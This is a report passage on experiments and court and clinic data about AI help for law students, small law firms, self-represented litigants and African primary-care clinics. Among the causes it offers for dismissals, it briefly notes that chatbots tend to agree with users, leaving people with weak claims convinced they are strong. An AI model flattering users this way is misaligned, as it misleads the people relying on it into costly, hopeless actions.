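In experiments, AI made law students faster and, on some tasks, better, and it helped the weakest students most. Court records seem to contradict these results. They show what happens to some bad legal work, because a lawyer's written argument faces an opponent who is paid to find its mistakes and a judge who has to rule on it. Lawyers from very small firms keep citing cases that do not exist, and people without lawyers are filing many more lawsuits but winning no more often than before.

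### Law students with GPT-4

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomized trial of AI help with legal work. In summer 2023, 59 students at the University of Minnesota Law School each completed four tasks that junior lawyers often do. They drafted a complaint (the document that starts a lawsuit), a contract between a homeowner and a house painter, and an employee handbook section on breaks for pumping breast milk, and they wrote a memo advising a client whether to put an allergy warning on a product. Each student used GPT-4 on two tasks and no AI on the other two. The researchers graded the work on a law school's four-point scale without knowing who had used AI.

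| Task | Grade without GPT-4 | Grade with GPT-4 | Change in time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 3.14 | 3.31 | −24% |
| Contract | 3.00 | 3.24 | −32% |
| Employee handbook | 3.20 | 3.26 | −21% |
| Client memo | 2.92 | 2.85 | −12% |

Only the gain on the contract was statistically significant, at about two thirds of the difference between a B and a B+. The time savings were more consistent, and were about the same for slow and fast workers.

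On the tasks where GPT-4 helped, quality improved most for the students who earned the lowest grades without AI, and little for those who earned the highest. Grades on the contract also became less spread out, with the standard deviation falling from 0.56 to 0.40. On the memo, which required students to read four court cases and apply them to the client's problem, the standard deviation rose slightly, from 0.69 to 0.76. GPT-4 seems to have narrowed the gap between students in writing up known terms, but not in legal analysis.

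These students had help that a solo lawyer lacks. They watched about two hours of training videos, which told them to think through each assignment before asking GPT-4. The researchers also supplied the legal rules for the complaint, the terms of the contract and the cases for the memo. Students had to find the law themselves only for the handbook, and GPT-4 barely changed the grade on that assignment. The weakest student at a highly ranked law school is also far more capable than the weakest lawyers in the profession.

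In a survey before they saw their grades, the students correctly identified the tasks on which GPT-4 had helped most, a more encouraging result than most of the evidence on people's ability to judge AI's work. They may have done better than the people who took the logic test with ChatGPT because they had training, or because rating a tool is easier than rating one's own answers.

### A tool that looks up the law

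The next trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025), tested newer AI with 127 students at the law schools of Michigan and Minnesota. Each student did six tasks: two without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent AI. The tasks included an email to a client, a legal memo and an analysis of a complaint. The researchers developed them with working lawyers, according to Michigan's law school magazine, Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025).

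o1-preview was an early reasoning model from OpenAI, which means that it worked through a problem in steps before answering. Vincent is a legal research product from the company vLex. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first searches a collection of legal sources for relevant passages and a language model then writes an answer based on them. The model does not have to rely on what it absorbed in training, and the user can look up the sources.

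LawNext's *another new study of legal ai shows some models can significantly improve* (2025) reported that Vincent and o1-preview both improved the quality of work on four of the six tasks. Best of AI, a site that summarizes AI news, puts the quality gain with o1-preview at 10 to 28 percent. Productivity rose on five of the six tasks. The first version of the paper gave productivity gains of 38 to 115 percent with Vincent and 34 to 140 percent with o1-preview, and a later version gives 50 to 130 percent for the two tools together. These are average gains, so they do not show whether the weaker students caught up.

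The tools differed in how often they led students into hallucinations, which are false statements that an AI system presents as fact. In law, the best-known kind is the fabricated citation, a reference to a court case that the AI invented. o1-preview made students' analysis deeper but added some hallucinations. Students using Vincent had about as many as students working without AI, though vLex claimed in *Ready for Primetime* (2025) that work done with Vincent contained fewer than the students' unaided work. On either account, students made some errors of this kind without AI.

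An AI system with access to real sources can still describe them wrongly. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and Surani (2024) tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two big publishers of American law. The tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of questions, less often than GPT-4, although LexisNexis had promised "hallucination-free" citations. Vincent may be better than those tools, but the students in the study by Schwarcz and colleagues could also correct mistakes before their work was graded, whereas Magesh and Surani graded the software's output directly. A tool that is wrong on a fifth of questions can be safe if the user reads the cases, but dangerous otherwise.

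### What judges have caught

In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan punished two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Hicks (2026) recounts in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* how the case, *Mata v. Avianca*, became the best-known example of an error that courts have since seen many times. A language model writes by predicting which words are likely to come next. Case citations have a fixed format (two names, a volume, a page, a court and a year), so a model can easily produce a convincing one for a case that doesn't exist.

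Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material in legal filings. It held 712 decisions in December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by November 23, 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). American courts account for about two thirds of them, partly because their records are easier to search. A separate British list, which includes suspected cases, reached 100 in October (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

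The number of new cases may now be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By late November he had logged 117 for the fourth quarter, which at that pace would reach about 200 by the end of December. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models, but some of it will probably disappear because he keeps finding older decisions. Only about 1,390 of the roughly 1,620 cases he has added since last December are from 2026, so about 230 must date from earlier years.

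Charlotin told Robert that he does not think there are many cases, all things considered. American federal courts alone receive more than 150,000 civil cases a year, so 2,334 decisions worldwide over three and a half years is very small by comparison. But the database contains only errors that somebody noticed and a judge then wrote about. It leaves out fabricated citations that nobody checked and those that a colleague found and deleted before filing.

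Fabricated citations are also among the easiest AI errors to find, since anyone can search for the case and see that it isn't there. Noticing that a real case does not support the argument takes much more work. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees. The defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations and invented statements of law. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted revising the brief with AI without checking the citations, and filed a corrected version. The correction removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases. Better models may change legal drafting as they changed software, where programs that would not run nearly disappeared but insecure ones remained common.

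### Nine in ten of the firms were small

Courts most often catch AI errors in filings by lawyers who work alone or in small groups. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, studied 114 American cases from Charlotin's database, decided between June 2023 and early October 2025, in which a lawyer's filing contained errors proven or suspected to come from AI. The cases involved 129 firms or offices, because some had lawyers from more than one firm.

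| Size | Firms or offices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50.4% |
| 2 to 25 lawyers | 51 | 39.5% |
| 26 to 100 lawyers | 4 | 3.1% |
| 101 to 700 lawyers | 5 | 3.9% |
| More than 1,000 lawyers | 2 | 1.6% |
| Government offices | 2 | 1.6% |

Pfefferkorn sometimes had to guess that a lawyer worked alone, for example when the lawyer had no website and the firm's name was "Law Office of" someone. Wrong guesses would mostly move firms between the first two rows.

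Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, all of them solo practitioners or members of small firms. One family-court lawyer appeared in four cases within 30 days. The AI tool is known in only 34 of the cases. ChatGPT was involved in 18 of those, Westlaw's tools in 6 and LexisNexis's in 3, so paying for a specialized product did not always prevent the problem.

These figures may reflect how many briefs small firms file, so they are not strong evidence that AI is most dangerous in the weakest firms. Pfefferkorn also describes the profession as "dominated by small and solo practices". If small firms file nine briefs in ten, they will account for about nine errors in ten even if they are as careful as large ones.

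Of the 127 private firms in the sample, 116 (91 percent) had 25 lawyers or fewer and 11 had more. The table shows how the small firms' rate of incidents per brief would compare with that of the larger firms, depending on what share of all lawyers' briefs small firms file.

| Share of briefs that small firms file | Incidents per brief, compared with larger firms |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10.5 times as many |
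| 75% | 3.5 times as many |
| 90% | 1.2 times as many |
| 95% | About half as many |

Pfefferkorn gives no figure for small firms' share of briefs, and their share of firms is a poor substitute. If a city had 95 small firms that each filed 12 briefs a year and 5 large firms that each filed 76, small firms would make up 95 percent of the firms but file only 75 percent of the briefs. Large firms handle much of the litigation between companies, which produces a great deal of paper, so small firms probably file fewer than 91 percent of all briefs. If so, courts catch small firms more often than their share of briefs would predict, but the difference could be anywhere from slight to several-fold.

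Even a proven difference would not show that small firms are worse at checking. They might use AI more because they have no junior lawyers to do the research, or they might use cheaper tools. Their opponents might also be more likely to look up every case.

Pfefferkorn's data also allow a comparison that does not depend on counting firms. Most lawsuits have a plaintiff and a defendant, so lawyers for the two sides should file roughly similar numbers of briefs. Yet the errors came from plaintiffs' lawyers in 64 cases and defendants' lawyers in 35. The other 15 cases, such as bankruptcies, fit neither category. Small firms often represent individuals who sue, while the companies and public bodies they sue can more often afford large firms. The gap is mild evidence that firm size matters, though plaintiffs' lawyers may differ from defense lawyers in other ways, such as being paid only if they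 win.

Scientific publishing allows a better test, because researchers can also count the papers without errors. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audits 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimates that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 references to works that do not exist. These were especially common in papers by small teams and early-career authors. The number of small teams can't explain this, because the audit also covered their correct references. Small teams may use AI more, so the cause could be heavier use, weaker checking or both. But the scientific data make it more likely that the pattern among law firms is real.

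An understaffed legal office can also find the errors before a judge does. Experienced public defenders, who represent people too poor to hire a lawyer, put 100 questions to NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user supplies. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) reports that they found problems including hallucinated citations and answers that missed legal nuances. They could judge the answers because they already knew the law. A solo lawyer taking a first bankruptcy case could put 100 questions to the same tool but would not know which answers were wrong.

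### More people are suing without a lawyer

Pfefferkorn left out another 160 American cases because the litigants had no lawyer. American courts call such litigants "pro se", and they account for most of the decisions in Charlotin's database. They are individuals, not low-capacity organizations, but they show what AI does for people with no legal expertise.

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) analyzes more than 4.5 million federal civil cases not brought by prisoners. For about twenty years, roughly 11 percent involved a self-represented litigant, but the share rose to 14.5 percent in fiscal year 2024 and 16.8 percent in 2025. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490, while the number with lawyers on both sides changed little.

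The growth came almost entirely from self-represented plaintiffs, whose number nearly doubled, while the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly. The growth was also concentrated in types of case that people had often brought without a lawyer before AI, such as civil rights and foreclosure cases. In fields such as patents, where people rarely went without a lawyer, the share who did barely changed.

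AI could have improved or worsened the results of these lawsuits. Better drafting should help people win, but easier drafting should also tempt people to file weak claims. Shah and Levy compared cases that ended within 180 days.

| How self-represented cases ended | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| A judge dismissed the case | 60% | 63% |
| The parties settled | 20% | 23% |
| The self-represented side lost | 19% | 13% |
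| The self-represented side won | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The mix is similar enough that Shah and Levy see no clear change in the quality of the cases. AI may have made no difference to a person's chances, or it may have improved individual complaints while also bringing in weaker claims. Either way, settlements rose from about 390 to more than 900 a quarter because there were more cases. Some of the people who settled would have received nothing if they had not been able to write a complaint.

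Each case also produces more work. In the spring of 2025, self-represented cases averaged 23.3 court log entries, such as motions, responses and orders, in their first 180 days, compared with 16.9 before AI. The figure for cases with lawyers rose too, from 18.2 to 22.5. If both sides use AI to write more, neither gains an advantage and the judge has more to read.

### Is AI the cause?

To test whether people were using AI, Shah and Levy ran 1,600 federal complaints through Pangram Labs software that detects AI-written text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022 and 66 of the 800 since, with the share reaching 18 percent by early 2026. The results show that AI text has reached the courts, but the sample included complaints by lawyers and too few by self-represented people to show how much of the text came from people without lawyers.

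Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* disputes both Shah and Levy's method of detecting AI text and their conclusion. AI detectors often fail on kinds of text their makers didn't test, and the benchmark Shah and Levy relied on did not include legal documents. Detectors also tend to flag writing by non-native English speakers as AI-generated and to miss AI text that someone has reworded. The response mistakenly describes all 1,600 complaints as filings by self-represented people.

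The criticism of the detector does little to weaken the evidence for the trend. If the software often mistook human legal writing for AI, it should have flagged more than one complaint from before ChatGPT. If it missed some AI text, the true share would be higher than 18 percent. The detector could still be wrong about any particular complaint.

There is a stronger argument that self-represented filings have risen for reasons other than AI. Household debt and missed payments have grown, and people who cannot pay their bills cannot pay a lawyer. These filings also rose after the 2008 financial crisis, long before ChatGPT. In 2025 the federal government cut back its enforcement of consumer protection and civil rights law, which left more people to bring their own cases.

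Some of Shah and Levy's data count against these explanations. People who fall behind on their debts usually get sued, but the number of self-represented defendants fell. The retreat in enforcement began in 2025, so it can't explain the jump in the 2024 fiscal year, which ended in September 2024. Still, there was no randomly assigned control group without chatbots, and Shah and Levy do not claim to have identified a causal effect. In Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts said that no one has yet shown whether AI is producing lawsuits that would not otherwise exist. AI is probably responsible for part of the rise, but how much is unknown.

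### More citations, more dismissals

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), which also circulates as *Artificial Access to Justice*, found nearly the same rise in the share of self-represented plaintiffs, from 11.3 to 16.9 percent. It then examined 12,842 of their complaints in two broad categories, civil rights and cases under various federal statutes.

Cohen-Sasson had no record of who had used AI, so the study flags complaints that score high on a combination of three stylistic features. AI text tends to have sentences of similar length, a wider range of words, and more of certain words that chatbots overuse. After ChatGPT's release, the flagged share of complaints written without a court's standard form rose by 13.9 percentage points. Some flagged writers probably did not use AI, since a few complaints from before ChatGPT were also flagged. Some AI users surely went unflagged.

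| Freely written complaints since ChatGPT | AI-flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.01 | 4.40 |
| Judge dismissed the case | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Case ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, if there was a judgment for either side | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The flagged complaints contained over a third more citations than the others, yet judges dismissed them more often. The difference in win rates, 3 of 47 judgments against 28 of 333, rests on too few wins to be meaningful. People who had not appeared in the data before filed 79 percent of the flagged complaints and 70 percent of the others, so a handful of habitual litigants can't explain the pattern.

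Cohen-Sasson offers three possible reasons for the dismissals. AI may supply legal language but not the specific facts, known only to the plaintiff, that federal judges look for at this stage to decide whether a claim is plausible. Easier drafting may also lead people to file claims that they would once have dropped. And chatbots tend to agree with their users, so a person with a weak claim may come away convinced that it is strong, where a lawyer would often have said no. Only the first reason would mean that AI produced a worse complaint than the same person would have written alone.

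Timing may also explain part of the gap in dismissals. The study covers only cases that had ended, and flagged complaints became more common each quarter, so they are newer on average. A recent case that has already ended must have ended quickly, and cases that end quickly are mostly dismissals. Cohen-Sasson warns that many recent cases are still pending, and the gap could shrink as they finish. The gap in citations does not have this problem, but on the courts' standard forms, flagged complaints had fewer citations than the others.

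Law360 Pulse interviewed two people who described opposite experiences. Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google, contacted about 80 lawyers and legal organizations but could not find a lawyer to sue four universities that had rejected his son. Zhong and his son drafted the lawsuits with AI and partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of them. James Tyminski, a lawyer in Ohio, described an opponent without a lawyer who filed five or six very long revised complaints, apparently written with AI. The court struck most of them and then ended the case. Tyminski thought a lawyer would have won her something.

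Zhong's realistic alternative was not to sue, so even a small chance of winning was an improvement. Tyminski's opponent may have had a claim that a lawyer would take. If AI made her feel she could do without a lawyer, it did harm.

### What individuals can show about organizations

Results for self-represented litigants don't measure how AI affects small law firms or small businesses. A self-represented litigant usually has only one case, so they can't learn from later ones. A law firm handles many similar cases, can lose its license, and can turn down clients with hopeless cases. A small company generally has to appear through a lawyer in federal court.

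The results for self-represented litigants show what happens when AI improves drafting but nobody supplies the judgment, much as in the Benzell and Myers model. A solo lawyer in a familiar field can judge AI drafts, and so should gain much more from them. A solo lawyer in an unfamiliar field is closer to the self-represented litigant, though a license and some training in reading cases still help. The results may also apply to landlords, shop owners and others who deal with contracts and official letters without a lawyer, but no court checks most of those documents.

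### Why experiments and court records disagree

The two kinds of evidence can both be right, partly because they measure different things. An experiment averages the grades on everyone's work, while Charlotin's database lists only failures. Suppose a lawyer writes 200 briefs that would each earn a 3.0 without AI. With AI, 199 of them earn a 3.2 and one cites invented cases and earns nothing. The average rises to 3.18, so an experiment would show a benefit, but the floor falls for the client whose brief cited invented cases, and the court record would show only that failure. The students in the GPT-4 trial produced only 118 documents with AI, so the trial could easily have missed an error that rare.

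The experiments also left out the steps where weak lawyers and litigants go wrong. Researchers chose the tasks and mostly supplied the facts and the law. In practice, someone first has to decide whether the client has a claim, which facts matter and which court to go to, and good drafting does not correct mistakes in those decisions.

The readers also differed. Choi and colleagues had no reason to look for false quotations unless their grading scheme called for it, but an opposing lawyer can win a case by finding one. Fluent prose and a full set of citations, which AI produces easily, may also raise a grade but count for little when a judge decides whether to dismiss a complaint.

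Finally, an experiment gives the same tasks to people with and without AI, but in the courts AI can also change which cases are filed. If it leads thousands of people with weak claims to sue, the average result can stay flat or get worse even though each of them writes a better complaint than they would have without it. To separate the effect on drafting from the effect on which cases are filed, researchers would have to give AI to a random half of a group of small firms or litigants who already had cases, then follow those cases to the end. They could then count settlements and dismissals as well as grade the documents.

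## Do AI checks in under-resourced clinics improve care?

Researchers have tested AI assistance in a randomized trial in medicine, but not in the courts. In Kenya, they gave an AI system to half of the health workers in a chain of clinics, then phoned the patients to find out how they were. The AI improved the clinics' records but made no measurable difference to whether patients recovered.

### Patients who never see a doctor

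Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi that are open day and night and handle about 400,000 visits a year. Most patients see a clinical officer, who diagnoses and prescribes alone. Clinical officers have three years of training and a one-year internship. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), clinical officer Vyonne Njeri says her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to ask.

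Penda is better organized than many clinics that rely on such staff. Its officers lack a doctor's expertise, but Penda trains them, has laboratories, audits its records and employs managers who notice mistakes. An earlier system of automatic reminders raised Penda's compliance with national treatment guidelines from 40 percent to over 90 percent within a year.

### How AI Consult checks a record

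*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI system, which Penda calls AI Consult. The officer fills in the patient's electronic record as usual, entering the main complaint, notes on the history and examination, tests, diagnosis and medicines. Each time the officer finishes one of these fields, the software sends the record so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. It also sends instructions that cover Kenyan diseases and guidelines, with examples of serious and minor problems.

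The model returns a color, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average. Green means the model found no problem. Yellow appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The officer can then change the record, which triggers another check, or leave it alone.

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes an officer who diagnosed tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test also showed anemia. The copilot, AI Consult, flagged the anemia, and the officer added it to the diagnosis so that the patient could get treatment. In another case, a clinician named Njeri saw a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

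In the legal experiments, chatbots wrote a draft and users had to find its mistakes. With AI Consult, the officer writes first and the AI looks for mistakes, as Copilot did when Mousavi and colleagues asked it to review finished code. The officer still has to reach a diagnosis, and so keeps practising. If the AI misses a problem, the patient is usually no worse off than without it, unless the officer sees the green check mark and stops looking. But the AI can only check what the officer has typed, so it will miss a rash that nobody recorded.

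### Fewer errors in the records

Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of the officers in each of 15 clinics in early 2025. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits, about half of them to officers with the tool. Then 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which officers had the tool.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Range |
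|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 22% to 41% |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 1% to 19% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% |

These are relative reductions. The physicians found one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits, which implies that about 57 percent of records contained a treatment error without AI and 49 percent with it. They still found a treatment error in 34 percent of records where AI Consult's final rating of the treatment was green, compared with 68 percent where it was red.

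The physicians judged the officers' notes, test results, diagnoses and prescriptions without meeting the patients. By the end of the study, officers with AI wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490. A physician reading a fuller note can't tell whether the officer examined the patient more carefully or only wrote more down. This probably matters most for history-taking, where the improvement was largest. But the physicians also reviewed the actual prescriptions and found fewer wrong medicines. When two physicians rated the same record, they agreed only moderately on whether it contained an error.

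OpenAI had a commercial interest in the result. It funded the study, chose the physicians and helped to analyze the data, and seven of the 18 authors worked there. Assigning AI at random and not telling the physicians who had it protect against some kinds of bias, but not against choosing a measure that favors the product.

Patients reported little difference. Penda phoned them after eight days, and about 39 percent answered. Among those who answered, 3.8 percent of patients seen with AI were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of those seen without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Patients' opinions are also a poor guide to the quality of care. People who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely than others to seek care elsewhere, perhaps because they got the medicine they wanted.

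### The tool worked better after coaching

For the first month, officers with access to AI Consult often ignored its red alerts. The tool also ran silently for officers without access, so Penda could count the alerts they would have seen. In both groups, 35 to 40 percent of visits ended with a red alert unresolved.

Penda then had respected colleagues coach the officers, and told each officer how they ranked on unresolved alerts. The share of visits with an unresolved alert fell to 20 percent among officers with AI and stayed near 40 percent among the others. Officers with AI made 4 percent fewer treatment errors than the others in the first month, which could be chance, and 13 percent fewer afterwards. A clinic with one nurse and no manager could buy the same software but would have nobody to do the coaching.

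The officers with AI also seemed to learn to make fewer mistakes before it commented. The share of their visits in which the first check of any field came back red fell from 45 to 35 percent, but it did not fall among the other officers. By contrast, the students who practised math with a plain chatbot did worse without it afterward. Some officers may only have learned to write notes that the AI would accept.

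### The trial that followed the patients

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report a stricter test at all 16 clinics between April and July 2025. They randomly gave AI Consult to 52 clinical officers and withheld it from 51. In this cluster-randomized trial, all of an officer's patients were in the same group. If patients had been randomized individually, an officer could have applied what the AI said about one patient to another who was meant to be treated without it.

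The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no part in the trial's design or analysis. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 of the records without knowing which officers had AI. The odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with AI for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. For example, if half of the records without AI were good, 63 percent would be good with it.

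The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned hospital or emergency care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or a dangerous prescription. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two physicians reviewed each possible failure. The analysis includes 9,347 of the 9,691 patients who enrolled.

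| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) |
| Went to hospital or died | 17 | 14 |
| Fever patients who got an antibiotic | 135 of 170 (79%) | 110 of 145 (76%) |
| Fever patients whose antibiotic treatment was correct | 79 of 170 (46%) | 61 of 145 (42%) |
| New high blood pressure patients who started treatment | 36 of 153 (24%) | 23 of 132 (17%) |

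All of these differences could be due to chance. The last three rows are also process measures, but they count what officers prescribed instead of rating how good the record looks. They show no improvement, although the numbers are small. But officers with AI spent about 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics, several times the 4 cents that the AI cost.

### Why the adjusted result points the other way

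Failure was slightly more common with AI before adjustment. But in the trial's main analysis, which adjusted for the clinic and the officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI.

The adjustment matters because the two groups' patients were spread differently across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients in the trial saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If some clinics have sicker patients, the raw totals partly reflect differences between clinics rather than between officers with and without AI.

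| | Patients with AI | Failures | Patients without AI | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 1,000 | 30 (3.0%) | 500 | 20 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 500 | 5 (1.0%) | 1,000 | 13 (1.3%) |
| Both clinics | 1,500 | 35 (2.3%) | 1,500 | 33 (2.2%) |

Patients in the AI group do better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of them go to the clinic where treatment fails more often. Something similar probably happened in the trial, where the estimate favored AI at 14 of the 16 clinics.

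### How large a benefit could the trial have missed?

The estimated odds ratio for treatment failure with AI is 0.77, with a range from 0.55 to 1.08. Without AI, about 20 patients in 1,000 had a treatment failure. An odds ratio of 0.77 would lower that to about 15, 0.55 would lower it to about 11, and 1.08 would raise it to nearly 22. Agweyu and colleagues used a different statistical model to estimate the change directly and got 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. These data are consistent with AI preventing half of all failures or slightly increasing them.

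If the estimate of 5 fewer failures per 1,000 visits is right, using AI Consult for all of Penda's 400,000 yearly visits would prevent about 2,000 failures a year, at about $8 in AI model fees per failure prevented.

The researchers planned the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2 percent to 1 percent, but AI would have to be very effective to halve the failure rate. In the 2025 study, it reduced treatment errors by 13 percent. If every failure came from a treatment error, and the errors AI prevented were as dangerous as the rest, failures would also fall by 13 percent, from 20 per 1,000 to about 17. Under the assumptions Agweyu and colleagues used to plan their trial, detecting that drop would take about 130,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that about 139,000 would be needed to detect a meaningful difference.

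The true effect could be smaller still, because many patients recover whatever the officer does. Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, makes this point in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. If an officer with AI stops prescribing antibiotics for colds, the records improve, but patients recover no faster. The effect could also be larger if AI Consult mostly prevents the dangerous errors that trigger red alerts.

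A trial of this size would show better records and an unchanged failure rate whether the tool modestly improved care or improved only the records.

### Physicians who saw the same patients

A study in Nigeria comes closer to separating them. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, worked with 21 community health workers, who have a three-year diploma, at two private clinics in Kano. Each worker examined a patient, wrote a care plan, received comments from an AI model, and revised the plan. A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient, and afterwards judged both versions of the plan without being told which was which. The study covered 660 patients, but a software error left usable judgments from these physicians for only about 450.

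The workers changed their prescriptions for 54 percent of patients and said after 95 percent of visits that the AI had helped them give better care. But the physicians who had seen the patients found errors in 64 percent of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones. The AI reduced the share of plans that lacked a necessary medicine by 2.5 percentage points, from 38 percent, and slightly increased the number of useless tests.

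Academic physicians also judged the plans for 59 of the patients from written records, as physicians had in the first Penda study. They found that the share of plans with errors fell by 16 percentage points after revision, but the physicians who had met these patients found a drop of only 4 points, which could be due to chance. Much of the disagreement was about patients with high blood pressure, for whom the AI recommended extra care. The academics may have better understood the long-term risks, while the clinic's physicians may have known that these patients had come about something else and were unlikely to follow the advice.

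This weakens the first Penda study, because reviewers who read only the records may see improvements that someone who has met the patient does not. But the physicians in Kano were an imperfect standard too, since laboratory tests showed that they, like the health workers, had failed to test most of the patients with anemia or a urinary infection. The health workers also knew that a physician would treat every patient, so they may have thought less hard about the AI's comments.

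### Telling good advice from bad

The AI in Kano made 3.8 suggestions per patient, and 53 percent of them would have brought the worker's plan closer to the physician's. Workers followed about a third of the suggestions, and 58 percent of those brought the plan closer, only slightly better than picking at random. The advice was limited partly because the AI had only the information the worker recorded. When the researchers gave it the physician's notes on the same patient's symptoms, its advice on tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's. Current models would probably give better advice.

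*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a more worrying pattern in an earlier version of AI Consult, which gave advice only when an officer clicked a button. Physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations from 2024. The AI gave potentially harmful advice in 115 of them, and at least part of that advice ended up in the final record in 67 of those cases (58 percent). Officers acted on only 22 percent of the advice that would have reduced a risk to the patient. Follow-up reviews found that no patient was harmed.

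Officers probably followed bad advice more often than good because it often required no change, rather than because they preferred it. Most of the advice that reviewers rated a major safety concern did not introduce a new mistake. Often the AI had endorsed a wrong test or treatment that the officer had already written down. Good advice usually required a change, and officers left 62 percent of all the records as they were.

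The version in the 2026 trial gave mostly sound warnings. The physicians rated 92 percent of 1,000 red alerts as safe and appropriate and 4 percent as unsafe to some degree. Officers followed 20 percent of the alerts fully and 57 percent partly, and ignored the rest. The physicians thought 72 percent of the officers' decisions about whether to follow an alert were unjustified. With warnings this good, most patients would be better off if officers followed them more often, but officers who followed every alert would also act on the unsafe ones.

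### Did the least skilled gain most?

None of these studies reports results separately for officers who were weaker before they got the AI. The 2026 trial compared patients by age, condition and time of visit, and found no clear difference. In the 2025 study, most officers became better at resolving red alerts after the coaching, but the tenth of officers who left the most alerts unresolved got worse towards the end. Korom and colleagues suspect that these officers had stopped paying attention. If they were also the weakest clinicians, the tool helped the weakest clinicians least.

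Studies in better-equipped hospitals suggest that less experienced doctors can gain the most from AI advice but are also harmed the most when it is wrong. In *Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026), which tested AI advice on treating liver cancer, junior doctors with AI chose the right treatment in 73 percent of cases, compared with 67 percent for more senior doctors without it. The doctors who started lowest improved most, although chance may explain some of that. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent, while that of the most experienced fell from 82 to 46 percent.

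Other research on less-trained health workers in Africa is at an earlier stage. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, collected 5,609 questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda and compared five AI models' answers with those of local clinicians. The study did not test how health workers use the AI's answers. Menon, Shimelash and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, described a plan to record Rwandan health workers' real consultations and study whether AI could improve their referrals and treatment plans.

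It is also unclear whether weaker clinics would gain more than Penda. The 2026 trial paper suggests they might, because Penda's already high standards left less room for improvement. But the safety review points out that Penda's officers could act on advice because they had supplies, laboratories and training. A clinic that has run out of malaria tests, for example, could not follow a reminder to test a patient.

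Penda could answer the question about individual officers with its existing software. AI Consult can run silently, so Penda could count each officer's unresolved red alerts for a month before switching the alerts on. It could then compare the officers who had the most unresolved alerts with similar officers who still had no access.

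## Can customers and inspectors still tell weak organizations from strong ones?

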